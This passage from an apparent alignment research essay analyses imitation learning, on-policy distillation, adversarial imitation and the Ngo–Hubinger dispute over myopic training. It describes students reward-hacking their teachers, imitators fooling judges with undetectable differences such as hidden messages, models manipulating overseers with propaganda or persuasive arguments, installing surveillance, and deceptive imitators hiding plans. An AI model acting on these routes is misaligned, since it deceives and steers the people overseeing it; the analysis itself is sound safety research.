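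*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests how loops could spread. When most of the scores are negative, an update mainly makes the student's words less likely, and words that are predictable to the teacher lose the least probability. On this account, training would suppress everything else more strongly than the loops, without any word being rewarded for its consequences. That is less alarming than a student that learns to steer its teacher, but the resulting text is just as bad.

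Cui and colleagues compared a successful case of distillation with one that collapsed. In the successful case, the student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. In the other, Qwen3-4B taught a smaller base model. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's. The training loss fell smoothly in both cases, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the collapse.

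They interpret the collapse as reward hacking. Their best evidence is a ranking, by the teacher's score, of responses the students wrote before training began. In the successful case, high-scoring responses were shorter and more often correct, whereas in the case that collapsed, the highest-scoring responses were long and repetitive. So a teacher that writes well can still give high scores to a student's bad responses. Two larger teachers showed a similar pattern.

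Even successful training didn't enable the students to solve new problems. With enough attempts and some checking by hand, the original student could solve 73 of the problems, and the two successfully trained students solved 65 and 63 of those and no others. The training made good answers more common, as one would expect from reinforcement learning on answers the student already gives. More attempts might have turned up problems that only the trained students could solve.

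Both papers offer remedies. Cui and colleagues ignored responses that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2% with the 4B teacher but helped much less with one of the larger teachers. Starting from a student already trained on ordinary examples avoided the collapse and gave an accuracy of 16.4%. Yu and colleagues limited the largest penalties and trained the student directly on likely next words that it was neglecting. This raised average accuracy over nine sets of maths problems from 6.9% to 20.3%, while standard on-policy distillation produced no improvement. Only 5.4% of responses lacked a final answer in the required form, compared with 65.5% under standard distillation.

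Two of these remedies bring back some ordinary imitation, in which the teacher chooses what the student should write. Theory also gives some reason to ask the teacher for more than a score. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that common algorithms can fail when no available student matches the teacher, and that fuller feedback than a score for the chosen action can greatly reduce the data needed.

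All the experiments on loops used small models and maths problems, and the failures were easy to see. A human overseer would certainly notice the same sentence repeated 149 times, but might not notice that a student's long argument was leading them, as they continued it, towards a conclusion they would never have reached alone. DAgger wouldn't remove that risk, because its expert also responds to situations the student created.

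### Training an imitator to fool a judge

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can assign a probability to any text, which a person can't do reliably. Adversarial imitation avoids this requirement by using a judge that, like Eva in Christiano's game, guesses whether the overseer or the imitator wrote an answer. Arbital describes the imitator's score as a reward for fooling the judge.

Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of answers from each. A perfect judge would give answer $a$ the following probability of being the overseer's:

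$$J(a \mid q) = \frac{O(a \mid q)}{O(a \mid q) + p_\theta(a \mid q)}, \qquad \log \frac{J}{1-J} = \log O(a \mid q) - \log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

If developers reward the imitator with a perfect judge's log odds that an output came from the overseer, the average reward is minus the reverse KL. Adversarial imitation with a perfect judge therefore has the same objective as on-policy distillation. For example, if an imitator gives C 10% of the time and the overseer gives it 0.1% of the time, the reward for C is −4.6, and training makes C rarer.

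A real judge is a learned reward model with flaws of its own, and the imitator is trained to get high scores from it. This brings back the incentive that imitation was supposed to remove, though in a somewhat milder form than usual, because the judge normally keeps training on the imitator's latest answers. If the judge misclassifies C as the overseer's work and the imitator learns to give C all the time, the judge can then learn that C usually comes from the imitator. The lasting danger is a difference that the judge can't detect at all, such as the messages hidden in the photographs of cat drawings.

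The imitator may also get credit for the judge's scores over a long series of actions. Suppose it plans surface lines well but tunnels badly, and the overseer proposes each about half the time. If the imitator always chooses a surface line at the start, all its later steps become easier to pass off as the overseer's. The judge may penalise the first choice a little, but the gain on a hundred later steps could outweigh that. This is an effect of the second part of the slope, which the training method here includes on purpose.

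### The dispute over myopic training

*Myopic training* rewards each action by itself and gives it no credit for later rewards. Hubinger and others hoped this would keep models from making dangerous long-term plans. Richard Ngo argued that it wouldn't, because the person who scores an action has to consider where it will lead.

Let $M(s,a)$ be how much an overseer approves of action $a$ in situation $s$. Ngo pointed out that one can always find a reward for ordinary, far-sighted training that makes the same actions best:

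$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an overseer gives a geological survey 9 out of 10 because it should lead to a good tunnel, and would give the best next step 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the equivalent reward for the survey is 9 − 0.9 × 10, or zero. A far-sighted learner would still do the survey because of the rewards that come later. Since the same reasoning about the future helps under both schemes, Ngo saw no reason to expect myopic training to produce a short-sighted model.

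He also thought manipulation could survive. In his example, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the novel includes propaganda in favour of AI. The supervisor judges the first paragraph by predicting the later ones. But a supervisor who predicts them in enough detail may be swayed by the propaganda and reward the plan.

Hubinger replied that this doesn't apply to imitative amplification, because the overseer writes their own answer and never judges what the model's answer would achieve. The overseer may think hard about the consequences of their own answer, but the loss only measures how closely the model's answer matches it, so the model isn't rewarded when a manipulative answer works. Ngo accepted this as a reasonable point but kept his overall conclusion, because he doubted that imitative amplification could compete with other methods.

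This is an advantage over approval, and the experiments on loops don't count against it, because their students trained on scores for their own text. But it concerns what training rewards, and Ngo asked Hubinger about what the model learns. If HCH pursues some goal, reproducing some of HCH's reasoning about that goal will help a model imitate it well. What in the training would favour a model that works out how HCH would pursue the goal over one that simply pursues it?

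Another participant saw no important difference between training a model to plan ahead and training it myopically to copy one that does. Hubinger answered that the two can differ internally. If the original has an odd habit, an imitator will reproduce it, while a model that pursues the original's goal will not. This suggests a partial answer to Ngo, much like Cohen's reply to Krueger. Likelihood training favours the imitator wherever the overseer's habits interfere with its goal, though such cases should become rarer as amplification makes overseers stronger.

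Hubinger agreed that short-sighted thinking matters much more than short-sighted training, and found it plausible that even far-sighted training could produce short-sighted thinking. Several others, including Ngo, agreed that such thinking would be useful but doubted that short-sighted training was likely to lead to it. The remaining disagreement is about inner alignment, specifically whether a network learns short-sighted or far-sighted reasoning when both fit the data.

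Rohin Shah gave a different defence of myopic training. He argued that a small mistake in a reward for long-term results can make a catastrophe the best policy, because most simple goals are easier to reach with more power. A small mistake in approval is much less likely to do that, since the overseer would also have to approve of the steps that lead there. Another participant added that HCH could tolerate independent errors on separate answers, but not an error about human values that influenced many other answers in the tree.

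*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) describes MONA, a recent form of the approval version. MONA trains the model on a person's judgement of whether each action is generally good, to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Because the person judges the model's own actions, MONA loses imitation's main protection, but it still gives no action credit for what follows.

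### Predictions that make themselves true

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, had earlier raised an objection to imitation itself. An imitator that acts in the world might accept a short period of poor imitation to install surveillance or make people more predictable, because it could then imitate them more accurately for years.

The reply was that it depends on the training. With fixed demonstrations, a model that installs cameras is penalised more, because the people in the data don't install cameras. Making people more predictable doesn't help either, because it can't change demonstrations they have already given. A model might still do these things if it had learned a goal of matching people in the world around it, but that would be a failure of inner alignment. By contrast, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for doing what a human labeller would choose in the same situation does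 favour Filan's strategy. A model would be unlikely to find that strategy by chance, but might find it if it understood its own situation.

The same thing can happen with words alone. Suppose a model forecasts which transit design an overseer will choose, and the overseer reads the forecast first. Half the time the overseer ignores it and picks design A with 80% probability. The rest of the time they pick whichever design the forecast favours. A forecast of 90% for A is then exactly right. A forecast of 40% is also exactly right, because the overseer then picks A only when they ignore the forecast. Both are *self-fulfilling*, because each is accurate only if the overseer reads it.

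Ordinary likelihood training moves the forecast towards whatever the overseer chose. The forecast can settle on either number, depending on where it starts, and the update doesn't favour the one that makes the overseer more predictable. Training that included the second part of the slope would favour 90%, which has an average penalty of 0.33 nats instead of 0.67. If the model could also write an argument that persuaded the overseer to choose B 99% of the time, the penalty would fall to 0.06. An equally persuasive argument for A would give the same penalty, since the penalty depends only on how predictable the overseer is.

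| Training design | Can outputs change what the model is scored on? | Does training reward them for doing so? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training on answers written beforehand | No | No |
| Likelihood training on answers written after reading the model's outputs | Yes | No, but it can settle on a self-fulfilling answer |
| On-policy distillation, each word scored alone | Yes | No, but text that escapes correction can spread |
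| On-policy distillation, whole answer scored | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial imitation over many steps | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning to match a labeller's later choices | Yes | Yes |
| Training several models and keeping the one that predicted best in use | Yes | Yes, through the choice of model |

Imitative amplification belongs in the second row because the overseer consults the current model before answering, so the model can influence the answers it is trained to copy. Hubinger worries that a model might simplify its own answers to make the overseer easier to predict. He expects this from a model that tries to minimise its loss over many questions, not from one that tries to match HCH on the current question.

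In a related discussion, one participant argued that training should remove the first kind of model, which gives a worse answer now to get easier questions later. The worse answer has a higher loss, so each update should push the model towards giving the best answer. That seems right for ordinary likelihood updates, although a model that hid its plan well enough would be under little of this pressure, as with a deceptive imitator.

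The case in the table's last row is easier to overlook because no single update rewards influence. Suppose developers run amplification five times with different settings and keep the run with the lowest final loss. They may be choosing the run whose overseers became most predictable, perhaps because its models gave them simple answers or always steered them the same way. A fairer comparison would test all five models on the same answers, from overseers whom none of them had helped.
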